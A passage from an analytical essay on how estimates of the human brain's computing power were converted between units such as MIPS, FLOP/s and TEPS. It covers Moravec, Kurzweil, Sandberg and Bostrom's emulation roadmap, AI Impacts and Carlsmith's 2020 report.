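The mistake affects any brain estimate converted with this equivalence. Moravec's 100 million MIPS becomes 2×10^15 additions per second at 20 million additions per MIPS, but 6×10^13 at 0.6 million.

### The roadmap's table of estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom list more than a dozen earlier estimates for the brain in an appendix. They say that units "have been converted into FLOPS and bits whenever possible", but many of the figures are still in their original units. The list includes estimates by Moravec, Merkle, Bostrom and Kurzweil, and less well-known ones such as those by Malickas (1996), Dix (2005) and Tuszynski (2006).

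| Estimate | What it counts | Figure in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Signals at connections | 2×10^16 "FLOPS" |
| Dix, 2005 | Synaptic operations | 10^16 synaptic operations per second |
| Malickas, 1996 | Synaptic operations | 10^15 to 10^18 synaptic operations per second |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Bits in signals at synapses | 10^17 operations per second |
| Merkle, 1989, energy | Ranvier ops | 2×10^15 operations per second |
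| Merkle, 1989, retina | Analog adds | 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second |
| Moravec, 1988 to 1999 | Instructions | 10^8 MIPS |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | Switches between two states in microtubules | 10^28 "FLOPS" |

Kurzweil's estimate of 2×10^16 calculations per second is the number of neurons multiplied by the connections per neuron and the signals per second through each connection. It was converted to 2×10^16 FLOP/s, which is reasonable if each signal takes one addition. If each signal takes a multiply-accumulate, the figure only doubles, which is a small difference in a table that spans 16 orders of magnitude.

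But the same reasoning would justify converting Dix's and Malickas's estimates. Dix multiplied 10 billion neurons by 10,000 synaptic operations per cycle and 100 cycles per second, which is the same kind of product as Kurzweil's. The most likely reason for the different treatment is that Kurzweil used the word "calculation", which sounds like arithmetic, while "synaptic operation" sounds like biology.

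One FLOP per signal is also far less than the detailed simulations in the roadmap used. In 2006 Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons with 11 billion synapses on a supercomputer with a nominal speed of 11.5×10^12 FLOP/s. Most of the computing was for the synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate 1,045 FLOP/s per synapse, but the computer needed 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so real-time simulation would have taken up to 6 million FLOP/s per synapse. Kurzweil's converted figure is 200 FLOP/s per synapse. The difference shows how much a one-for-one conversion assumes about the model. It doesn't show that the brain needs the larger number, since most of the simulated detail may be irrelevant to thinking.

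Tuszynski's conversion is harder to defend. He treated the protein units of microtubules as bits that switch within nanoseconds, so each "FLOP" in the table is one bit switching. A floating-point addition takes thousands of these switches, so 10^28 switches per second could perform at most about 10^25 additions per second.

Merkle's figures are not in a computer unit, so leaving them unconverted was sensible. A Ranvier op does not correspond to any particular amount of arithmetic. However, the table loses the distinction between his Ranvier ops and his analog adds by calling both "operations". An analog add is one addition, so it would have been the easiest of these units to convert.

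Sandberg and Bostrom left Moravec's figure in MIPS, which is also defensible. A literal conversion would require his vision program, which may have used only whole numbers. Oddly, they relate MIPS to FLOP/s in the next appendix but don't explain why they didn't apply that relation to Moravec's figure. They may have seen that the relation describes computers rather than the needs of a program, or they may have compiled the table separately.

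A few entries suggest that nobody checked the units closely. The table attributes "1,000 MIPS neurons" to Moravec, who had assigned 1,000 MIPS to the whole retina. If each of 10^11 neurons ran at that speed, the brain would need a million times his estimate for the whole brain. An estimate by Seitz uses 50 to 200 billion neurons, 20,000 synapses per neuron and 40 impulses per second, for which the table gives 2×10^12 synaptic operations per second. That figure is 50 billion times 40, so it counts impulses and leaves out the synapses.

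The last entry seems to confuse two meanings of "FLOPS", a number of operations and a number of operations per second. It assumes 10^11 neurons divided into 10^4 compartments each, with 1,200 "FLOPS" per compartment, for a total of 1.2×10^18. The roadmap's own table of processing demands gives a similar figure, 10^3, for each compartment and each *millisecond*. If the 1,200 is also per millisecond, the total per second should be a thousand times larger.

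### How Sandberg and Bostrom fitted FLOP/s to MIPS

Sandberg and Bostrom needed the relation between MIPS and FLOP/s to forecast when affordable computers could run a brain model. They had estimated the requirements in FLOP/s, from 10^15 for a model of groups of neurons to 10^22 for a detailed electrical model. Their price data, from McCallum, were mainly in MIPS, so they compared the two ratings for computers that had both, using LINPACK results for FLOP/s.

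McCallum's MIPS column combines several performance scales, including Knight's index, IBM's relative ratings and Dhrystone, converted so that the VAX-11/780 rates 1. For example, the PDP-10's rating of 0.20 comes from a 1980 magazine table that gave it 166 thousand operations per second and the VAX 831 thousand. Ratings on such scales tend to be correlated. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* compares several of them for machines with more than one rating and finds straight-line relations on a logarithmic scale.

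On such a scale, a straight line means that

MFLOP/s = c × MIPS^k,

where MFLOP/s is millions of FLOP per second, c is a constant, and k is the slope of the line. If k is 1, a machine with ten times the MIPS has ten times the FLOP/s. The roadmap's fit gives k = 0.89, which means that it has only about 7.8 times as many.

The correlation between the logarithms of the two ratings is 0.79, and Sandberg and Bostrom call the link "fairly robust". The MIPS rating therefore accounts for 62% (0.79 squared) of the variation in the logarithm of FLOP/s. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because computers improved by nearly every measure over these decades. Some of it is circular, because for some machines the fit compares a LINPACK score with itself. McCallum lists the Cray-1 at 86 MIPS with a LINPACK speed of 12 MFLOP/s, and 86 is 12 divided by the VAX's LINPACK speed of 0.14. The same is true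 of the CDC 6500 and CDC 7600.

Scatter in the data may also push the exponent below 1. Ordinary least squares, which the roadmap uses for its first trend line, minimises errors in the predicted quantity, so scatter flattens the slope. If the exponent of 0.89 came from this method, predicting MIPS from FLOP/s instead and then solving for FLOP/s would give k = 0.89 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.4. A fit to the same computers could therefore have FLOP/s growing more slowly or faster than MIPS, depending on which rating it predicts.

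Sandberg and Bostrom suspected that early computers had lowered the exponent, because those machines needed one or more instructions for each numerical operation, while later ones could do several operations in one clock cycle. To check, they fitted separate five-year periods between 1970 and 2000, and repeated each fit with one computer left out at a time to see how much it depended on any single machine. The more reliable exponents were all close to 1. They rose significantly between 1986 and 1995, but Sandberg and Bostrom found little support for a lasting upward trend.

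Sandberg and Bostrom also divided the computers by price. Expensive machines had fewer FLOP/s per MIPS than cheap ones, which is surprising because supercomputers were built for floating-point work. The exponent for the cheap machines was slightly above 1. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that few machines had a known price and both ratings. The circular ratings may also have contributed to the result, because they fix a supercomputer's ratio at 0.14 MFLOP/s per MIPS no matter how much of its design serves floating-point arithmetic.

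They recommend an overall exponent of 0.8, calling it "probably a safe assumption". They add that the constant c varies by at least two orders of magnitude, so two computers with the same MIPS rating can differ a hundredfold in FLOP/s.

An exponent of 0.8 is conservative for forecasting because it lowers the predicted speed of future computers and delays the predicted arrival of brain models. But when it is used to convert a brain estimate from MIPS to FLOP/s, it lowers the number of FLOP/s the brain seems to need, which makes existing supercomputers look closer to matching the brain.

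### Two formulas and an unexplained constant

The roadmap derives two different forecasts from the fit. Both assume that one dollar bought 1 MIPS in 2007 and that MIPS per dollar grows tenfold every 5.6 years. In the first, P dollars bought 2.3 × P^0.8 MFLOP/s in 2007. In the second, each dollar bought 2.33 MFLOP/s in 2007, and the exponent is 0.88 and applies only to growth over time.

The two formulas give the same result for a computer that costs one dollar. For $1 million, the first gives 145,000 MFLOP/s and the second 2.33 million MFLOP/s, 16 times as much. The roadmap's figure for a network of simple firing neurons is 10^18 FLOP/s. A $1 million computer would reach that speed in about 2055 by the first formula and in 2042 by the second. The roadmap's table of dates lists 2042, so the final forecast did not use the recommended exponent of 0.8.

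Sandberg and Bostrom don't explain the constant of 2.3, and it doesn't match the older machines in McCallum's list. The following table compares those machines' LINPACK speeds, measured on a small problem of 100 equations, with the first formula's predictions.

| Computer | MIPS | LINPACK, MFLOP/s | Predicted, 2.3 × MIPS^0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600, 1964 | 5.36 | 0.48 | 8.8 |
| IBM 370/158, 1973 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
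| Cray-1, 1978 | 86 | 12 | 81 |
| VAX-11/780, 1979 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| Data General MV/20000, 1986 | 12.55 | 0.59 | 17 |
| VAX 8550, 1986 | 5.66 | 0.99 | 9.2 |

The predictions are 7 to 30 times too high. Moravec's unit is the VAX, and one VAX delivered 0.14 MFLOP/s on this LINPACK test. Larger LINPACK problems would have given some of the old machines higher scores. The constant may still suit computers of 2007, which had much better floating-point hardware.

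### Moravec's estimate in FLOP/s

Sandberg and Bostrom never put Moravec's 10^8 MIPS into their relation, but the calculation is short. With c = 2.3 and k = 0.8,

2.3 × (10^8)^0.8 = 2.3 × 10^6.4 ≈ 5.8 million MFLOP/s, or about 6×10^12 FLOP/s.

The next table repeats this calculation for the fitted exponent of 0.89 and for simple proportionality. The last column replaces 2.3 with the VAX's 0.14. All of these values are new calculations that do not appear in the roadmap.

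| Exponent k | With c = 2.3 | With c = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6×10^12 FLOP/s | 4×10^11 FLOP/s |
| 0.89 | 3×10^13 FLOP/s | 2×10^12 FLOP/s |
| 1 | 2×10^14 FLOP/s | 1.4×10^13 FLOP/s |

In the column for c = 2.3, varying only the exponent k changes the result by a factor of 40. This exaggerates the exponent's effect, because holding c fixed makes all the lines cross at 1 MIPS. A fitted line has to pass through the middle of the data, so a flatter line has a larger constant. If the lines crossed at 100 MIPS instead, the lowest and highest results would differ by a factor of 16.

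The spread in the constant matters at least as much. If c can be ten times higher or lower than 2.3, the results range from 6×10^11 to 2×10^15 FLOP/s. A one-for-one conversion of Moravec's figure, 10^14 FLOP/s, falls inside this range, but so does almost any other plausible conversion.

Another approach is to count the arithmetic in the program. In the weighted sum described earlier, two of every seven instructions are floating-point operations. If Moravec's vision program had the same mix, his 10^14 instructions per second would include about 3×10^13 FLOP/s. This happens to equal the result for k = 0.89 and c = 2.3, but that result is the LINPACK speed of a computer that could run the program. If the program did no floating-point arithmetic, the count would be zero and the LINPACK speed would be unchanged.

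### Far beyond the fitted machines

Moravec's estimate for the brain is also far outside the range of the data, so a straight line fitted to smaller machines may not hold there. At 1 MIPS per dollar, a $10,000 computer in 2007 would have run at 10,000 MIPS. Moravec's estimate is 10,000 times that, and more than a million times the Cray-1's rating.

A more basic problem with any exponent other than 1 is that the result depends on how the hardware is divided up, which has nothing to do with the brain. This matters because a very fast computer consists of many processors. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) listed additivity as a property of his bits-per-second measure, meaning that the power of several independent machines is the sum of their powers. The fitted relation is not additive. With k = 0.8 and c = 2.3, a single machine of 10^8 MIPS converts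 to 6×10^12 FLOP/s. Ten thousand machines of 10,000 MIPS each have the same total MIPS but convert to 4×10^13 FLOP/s, and 100 million machines of 1 MIPS each convert to 2×10^14.

Sandberg later used MIPS for brain models in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which simulated 100,000 possible futures to estimate when such models might arrive. He found that success is unlikely if a model needs more than 10^27 MIPS, which he described as roughly the level of a simulation that includes the brain's proteins. The roadmap puts that level at 10^26 FLOP/s. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, Sandberg's figure is ten million times larger. Either he wrote "MIPS" where he meant FLOP/s, or the simulation compared requirements in FLOP/s with hardware in MIPS, which would have made every requirement a million times too high.

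Graphics processors fit the relation even less well. Their many arithmetic units apply the same instruction to different numbers at once, so their FLOP/s can be far higher than one would expect from their speed on an ordinary program. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed that a shift toward such hardware could push the exponent above 1. They also mentioned a debate about whether to count consumer graphics processors at about $0.20 per billion FLOP/s, or 5,000 MFLOP/s per dollar, which is about 2,000 times the figure their formula gives for ordinary computers in 2007.

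Whether this speed is useful for a brain model depends on the program. A graphics processor is well suited to simulating synapses that all follow the same rule, but even with a high FLOP/s rating it could still be slow at a program full of branches and scattered memory accesses. We therefore can't work out how many graphics processors would do the same work from a FLOP/s figure that was converted from Moravec's MIPS using the ratings of old general-purpose computers.

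## How FLOP/s became the standard unit, 2004 to 2026

Most people who compared the early brain estimates with new hardware counted one instruction, calculation or operation as one FLOP.

In a short 2004 history of his predictions, Moravec wrote that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh G5 computers for about six million dollars and "benchmarked it at over 10 trillion ops". Ten trillion was his 1988 figure for the whole brain, but only a tenth of his 1998 figure. He did not name the benchmark, but it was probably LINPACK, the usual test for such clusters. If so, these "ops" were 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications. Elsewhere in the text, he also used "ops" for switching operations in the brain, the work of a vision program and the speed of a 1-MIPS mainframe.

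This swap could understate or overstate the cluster's speed. A VAX delivered 0.14 million FLOP/s for its 1 MIPS, while the 2008 roadmap's formula gives 2.3 million for a 1-MIPS computer of 2007. The cluster was seven times as fast as the 1988 estimate required if the first ratio is used, but less than half as fast as required if the second is used. This mattered little for Moravec's purpose, because he was predicting when a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion ops, and the cluster cost 600 times as much.

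In 2009 J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, made a similar comparison in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (short for "human equivalent processing power"). Two years earlier, he had expected a machine on Moravec's scale to cost $1,000 in about 2020. By 2009 graphics cards offered a couple of teraflops (trillions of FLOP/s) for roughly $500, which he said "puts a Moravec-level machine within reach of a hobbyist". In the next sentence, he said he would be happy to try to build an AI on such hardware, at least as far as "the raw MIPS" was concerned.

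Hall defines the Moravec level as 10^13.5, or about 3×10^13, operations per second. Reaching it would take about 16 two-teraflop graphics cards, costing $8,000 in total, which a keen hobbyist could perhaps afford. Using FLOP/s is harder to defend than the price estimate, because Moravec's figure of 100 instructions per detection came from programs on conventional computers. Graphics cards are very well suited to detecting edges, but they may not be as well suited to the brain's other work.

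Hall rated computers, the brain and human arithmetic by the base-10 logarithm of their operations per second. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, scored 3.7 for its instructions, and Deep Blue scored 12.5 for its chess. He expected Roadrunner, a supercomputer that IBM was building, to reach 15. He gave the brain 16 by counting its signals and dividing by ten, because neurons do not all fire at full speed. A person doing sums with pencil and paper scored about minus two, or one operation every 100 seconds. The scores for the brain and for pencil-and-paper arithmetic are 18 orders of magnitude apart, so the 16 clearly describes a computer that might replace the brain, not the amount of arithmetic a person can do.

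An online forecasting questionnaire from about 2008 gave Kurzweil's range of 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second as "100-1,000 TFLOPS" and compared it with the ten fastest supercomputers of that year. Users could load Kurzweil's estimate as a probability distribution centred on 10^14.5, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and Bostrom's 2×10^19 with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Both distributions appeared on the same scale, although Kurzweil had started from programs that perform the same functions as brain tissue and Bostrom from a detailed simulation of neurons.

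### Why FLOP/s was convenient

Supercomputers already had published LINPACK scores in FLOP/s, so anyone comparing a supercomputer's computing power with the brain's had the machine's figure in that unit. Graphics processors also had ratings in teraflops. MIPS was a poor measure of a graphics processor's speed because one instruction can start many arithmetic operations.

Neural networks gave researchers another reason to use FLOP/s. A network mostly computes weighted sums, so researchers can calculate the FLOP it needs from the sizes of its layers, without running it. They can also count the FLOP used in training, which sets the network's weights by running it on many examples and adjusting them after each batch. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train. Dividing these totals by the time available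 gives the speed needed in FLOP/s.

### AI Impacts' range and its conversion from signals

AI Impacts expressed most of the early estimates in FLOP/s. Its range of 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s matches the extremes of Sandberg and Bostrom's table, but neither extreme was originally expressed in that unit. The lower figure was Merkle's estimate in analog adds, and the upper figure was Tuszynski's estimate in microtubule switches.

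AI Impacts warns that it did not review these estimates and that some do not appear even superficially credible. The highest estimate is especially doubtful because Carlsmith cites the same 2006 work by Tuszynski for 10^21 FLOP/s, which is ten million times lower.

AI Impacts' own estimate starts from communication. AI Impacts argues that this is much easier to measure in the brain than computation, because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations and it is therefore unclear how many "operations" it performs. The estimate counts signals arriving at synapses:

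(1.8 to 3.2)×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals per second = 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 signals per second.

It then treats each signal as one traversed edge, which gives the brain a rating in traversed edges per second (TEPS). A computer's TEPS rating comes from a timed search of a large random network.

To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the ratings of eight supercomputers in both units. The median ratio was 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 9×10^15 to 3.4×10^17 FLOP/s.

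This conversion counts each signal as about 530 FLOP. That ratio comes from supercomputers, which can do about 530 FLOP in the time they take to follow one link, and not from anything that happens at a synapse. At one FLOP per signal, the same signal count would give only 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 FLOP/s.

The ratio also depends on which operations engineers chose to make fast. AI Impacts quotes John Gustafson of Intel, who said vendors had made 64-bit arithmetic so fast that it was "almost completely irrelevant" for predicting performance across the full range of applications. If manufacturers built in more arithmetic capacity than most programs can use because of the LINPACK ranking, the converted estimate for the brain includes the same surplus.

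Comparing the brain with computers directly in TEPS avoids this problem. In November 2014 the supercomputer Sequoia held the record at 2.4×10^13 TEPS, slightly above the bottom of the brain's range and about one twenty-seventh of the top. One headline about the estimate read "Human Brain 30 Times Faster than Best Supercomputers", which is true only at the top of the range. The benchmark's networks have an average of 32 links per node, compared with several thousand per neuron in the brain. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, since search time depends mainly on the total number of links.

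### Functional estimates made in FLOP/s

By the late 2010s, neural networks could do a few tasks about as well as people, so researchers could make functional estimates directly in FLOP/s, without converting from instructions per second. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made several in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by comparing the computing power a network needs for a task with the share of the brain used for a similar task.

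Carlsmith summarises two of these comparisons. Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu, needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. If recognising speech takes more than 0.1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain needs less than

10^9 ÷ 0.001 = 10^12 FLOP/s.

Google's translation system needs about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Drexler assigned 1% of the brain to this task, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

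Across all of Drexler's comparisons, a petaflop computer (10^15 FLOP/s) had 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity, which puts the brain at 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He stated the conclusion more cautiously in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, writing that petaflop systems "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain".

The weakest input is the share of the brain assumed to do the same task as the program. A speech recogniser produces text, while a person who hears the same sentence usually understands it too, so it is hard to say how much of the brain only turns speech into words. If the true share were a hundredth of what Drexler assumed, the estimate would be a hundred times higher.

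Carlsmith ran into the same difficulty with vision. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images per second. For his middle estimate, he assumed that fully human-level classification would take 100 times as much and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He called the inputs "very made-up", and other assumptions gave him estimates from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

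### Why Carlsmith chose FLOP/s

Carlsmith's 2020 report, for which he consulted more than 30 experts, is the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computation in FLOP/s. He chose the unit mainly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra was investigating when it would become feasible to train different types of AI system, and her framework needed brain estimates in FLOP/s as inputs. He adds that the choice limited the scope of an already broad project, and that the availability of FLOP/s had contributed to recent progress in AI.

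Moravec and Kurzweil had used their estimates to predict when a computer equal to the brain would become affordable, whereas Cotra asked about training. Training a system means running it many times, so a system that takes more computation to run generally takes more to train. When both quantities are expressed in FLOP, a brain estimate can serve as a starting point for estimating the computation needed for training.

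Carlsmith says his estimates do not require the brain to perform operations like FLOP. He assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the same tasks. He compares this to a builder who wants to know whether he has enough bricks for a bridge, when the only existing bridge across the river is steel. The builder can work out how many bricks would do the same job, although the steel bridge contains none. If he finds that 100,000 bricks are enough, a better design might still need far fewer. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer until someone explains what has to be the same.

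A reader's comment on AI Impacts' page shows how a FLOP/s equivalent can be misleading. Simulating three large molecules and a couple of thousand molecules around them in real time takes a very powerful computer, while imitating a Zilog Z80, a simple microprocessor, takes only a modest chip from the early 2000s. This does not mean that the molecules do more useful computation than the Z80.

### The early estimates in Carlsmith's review

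Carlsmith sorts the older estimates by method, so Merkle and Kurzweil each appear under two headings. The mechanistic group includes Merkle's count of synaptic operations, Bostrom's count of bits and Kurzweil's 1999 count of signals at connections. The functional group includes Moravec's and Merkle's retina estimates and Kurzweil's later estimates from models of hearing and the cerebellum.

He gives the simple mechanistic estimates a combined range of about 10^12 to 10^17. He notes that their basic units differ and says in an endnote that he did not investigate how these units compare with FLOP/s. He attributes most of the spread to different values for synapse count and firing rate.

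Units do matter for some of these estimates, including two lesser-known ones. In 1996 Robert Freitas multiplied 10^10 neurons by 10^3 synapses and 10 signals per second, and treated the product as 10^14 bits per second. Because the largest supercomputers used 64-bit words, he converted this to "about one teraflop". In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and one signal per second, and gave the product directly as 10^15 FLOP/s, with a warning about poorly understood complications. If Tegmark had also divided by 64, his estimate would have been 1.6×10^13 FLOP/s. The conversion changes the result by a factor of 64, more than the tenfold difference between their signal rates.

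Carlsmith cites Moravec's *Mind Children* for estimates of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina and 10^14 for the brain. According to Moravec, however, the book estimated 10^13 for the brain, and he revised this to 10^14 in the 1990s. Carlsmith also writes "calculations" where Moravec's 1998 article has instructions. His concluding table converts the calculations to FLOP/s with the note "assuming 1 calculation ~= 1 FLOP". Moravec and Hall had made the same substitution, but Carlsmith explicitly presents it as an assumption.

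### From signals to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith's own mechanistic estimate begins with a count much like Merkle's, but with a lower firing rate:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signal per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second.

Kurzweil's 2×10^16 signals per second is 20 to 2,000 times higher, largely because he assumed that every connection carries 200 signals per second.

In Carlsmith's simplest model, each signal takes one FLOP, a single addition, so the brain's synapses need 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. These FLOP can be much less precise than those in LINPACK. Most estimates he found for the precision of a synapse or a membrane voltage are 7 bits or less, so he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate.

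A more detailed model includes the timing of a signal's effects. Channels in the receiving cell's membrane open and close over about 20 milliseconds, and Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that modeling this takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP per signal to allow for other complications, which raises the upper end to 10^17 FLOP/s. He estimates a similar range for learning, the process by which synapses change their weights.

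A model of the brain must also compute whether each neuron fires. The least demanding model Carlsmith considers applies a very simple function to the summed input every 10 milliseconds and needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The much more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the flow of charged particles through the membrane every tenth of a millisecond and needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses. Carlsmith explains that he rounded aggressively and did not analyse the components separately, so the match is not independent evidence.

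Merkle's 10^16 and Kurzweil's 2×10^16 lie within this range, but that does little to confirm them, because Merkle and Kurzweil assumed a high rate of signals with one operation each, while Carlsmith reaches such values with fewer signals and many more FLOP per signal.

His range also assumes that a silent synapse requires no computation. A simulation that updates every synapse once per millisecond needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

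Some models of single neurons need still more FLOP/s. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and it needed seven layers to match the simulation well. Carlsmith calculated that this network uses 2×10^10 FLOP/s, or 2×10^21 for all the brain's neurons. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith found the result interesting but gave it limited weight, partly because the network had to predict voltages and individual impulses very precisely, and a smaller one might be adequate.

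Counting parts can also produce estimates that are far too high. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a graphics processor with 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation for the same reason, although a count at the wrong level could also miss something essential and come out too low.

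He considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

### The retina costed in FLOP

Carlsmith also used neural networks to revisit Moravec's starting point, the retina. Researchers have trained such networks to predict how retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve, fire in response to natural scenes. He calculated how much computation two of these networks would each need to model an entire retina.

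The first, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its predictions for salamander cells had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.8 for the reliability of the retina itself. Predicting one cell's output for one second takes about 2×10^10 FLOP. Most of this work is in the early layers, which many cells can share. For 2,500 cells, one for each point in the 50-by-50 image, the total rises only to 2.24×10^10 FLOP, or about 10^7 per cell. A million ganglion cells would then need

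10^6 cells × 10^7 FLOP/s = 10^13 FLOP/s.

This result depends heavily on how many cells share the early layers. In a typical experiment with 5 to 15 cells, the model needs about 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell, which would put the whole retina at 2×10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith chose the 2,500-cell version but admitted that he had no clear way to choose the right number.

The second network, by Batty and colleagues (2017), captured about 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells. It is a recurrent network, which means that it feeds its own state back in at the next time step. Each of its two layers has 50 units. The first layer combines a 31-by-31 patch of the image with its own previous 50 values, and the second combines the first layer's output with its own previous values. One step therefore takes

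(961 + 50) × 50 + (50 + 50) × 50 = 55,550 multiply-accumulates,

or about 110,000 FLOP. A step covers 0.83 milliseconds, so the network needs about 1.3×10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 10^8 and assumes one network per ganglion cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

Moravec's estimate for the retina was 10^9 instructions per second, so the two networks need 10,000 and 100,000 times as many operations per second. The change of unit doesn't explain the gap. If two of every seven instructions in Moravec's program were floating-point operations, as in the weighted sum described earlier, the program would need about 3×10^8 FLOP/s, which would make the gap wider.

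A better explanation is that the programs do different jobs. Moravec's detects edges and motion, while the networks predict when individual cells will fire. Moravec's estimate also leaves out some of what the retina does. The retina can anticipate motion, signal when an expected stimulus is missing, and suppress vision during rapid eye movements. But Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if such functions required four or five more orders of magnitude of computation, given that the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate.

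He suspects that the retina networks use more computation than the task requires. EfficientNet-B2 identifies what is in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, using about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. The salamander network uses twice as much to process a black-and-white patch with a twentieth as many pixels. Its designers wanted accurate predictions and had no particular reason to make it small. But neither retina network fully reproduces a retina. They were trained on only a narrow class of images and do not adapt to changes in light, so a complete model might need more FLOP/s.

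Scaling up to the brain adds further uncertainty. The following table shows the results for different ways of comparing the brain with the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10^9 calculations per second | From the 2019 network, FLOP/s | From the 2017 network, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
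| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^18 | 4×10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The range for mass and volume is wide because sources disagree about the size of the retina. Moravec used a weight of 0.02 grams in his later versions, but Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4 grams from an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres. With Sarpeshkar's value, the brain is only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4×10^12 instead of 10^14.

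Carlsmith treats the estimate from neural network models of the retina, 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, as weak evidence that the brain might need more than his mechanistic range. Moravec's method, which also starts from the retina, gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s with the same scaling factors. The two ranges do not overlap, even though both are now in FLOP/s.

### FLOP/s after 2020

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Some writing about the brain still uses older terms, such as Kurzweil's 2024 book, which gives its estimates in operations per second. FLOP/s figures for AI hardware today are often for 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while LINPACK scores are for 64-bit numbers.

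Machines with the same FLOP/s can also have very different amounts of memory. A V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them, costing about $100,000, reach the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain. But each holds only about 3×10^10 bytes. If every synapse's weight takes up one byte, storing 10^14 to 10^15 weights would take some 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, costing $30 million to $300 million. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, the weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more than he could store, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

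## How much of the disagreement was about units

Most early estimates are products of the same few factors: how many components the brain or retina has, how often each one acts, and how many operations each action counts as. Estimates that start from one piece of tissue also need a ratio to scale up to the whole brain. The table below gives these factors in the original units.

| Estimate | What it counts | How many | Times per second | Operations per event | Scale-up | Result, per second |
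|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Neurons switching | 4×10^10 | 1,000 | 1 | None | 4×10^13 bits |
| Moravec, 1988 | Edge and motion detections | 10^6 | 10 | 100 | 10^4 | 10^13 operations |
| Moravec, 1998 | Edge and motion detections | 10^6 | 10 | 100 | 10^5 | 10^14 instructions |
| Merkle, retina | Centre-surround results | 10^6 | 100 | 100 | 10^2 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^14 analog adds |
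| Merkle, synapses | Signals at synapses | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | None | 10^16 synaptic operations |
| Merkle, energy | One-millimetre jumps | 10 watts ÷ 5×10^-15 joules | – | 1 | None | At most 2×10^15 Ranvier ops |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Signals at connections | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | None | 2×10^16 calculations |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Bits in signals at synapses | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 | None | 2.5×10^17 bits, rounded to 10^17 "ops" |
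| Kurzweil, 2005, hearing | Steps of a program that locates sounds | 1 program | – | 10^11 per second | 10^3 | 10^14 calculations |
| Kurzweil, 2005, cerebellum | Steps of a simulation | 10^4 neurons | – | 10^4 per neuron per second | 10^7 | 10^15 calculations |
| Kurzweil, 2005, detailed | Steps of arithmetic in a model of each connection | 10^14 | 200 (100 in the book's appendix) | 1,000 | None | About 10^19 calculations |

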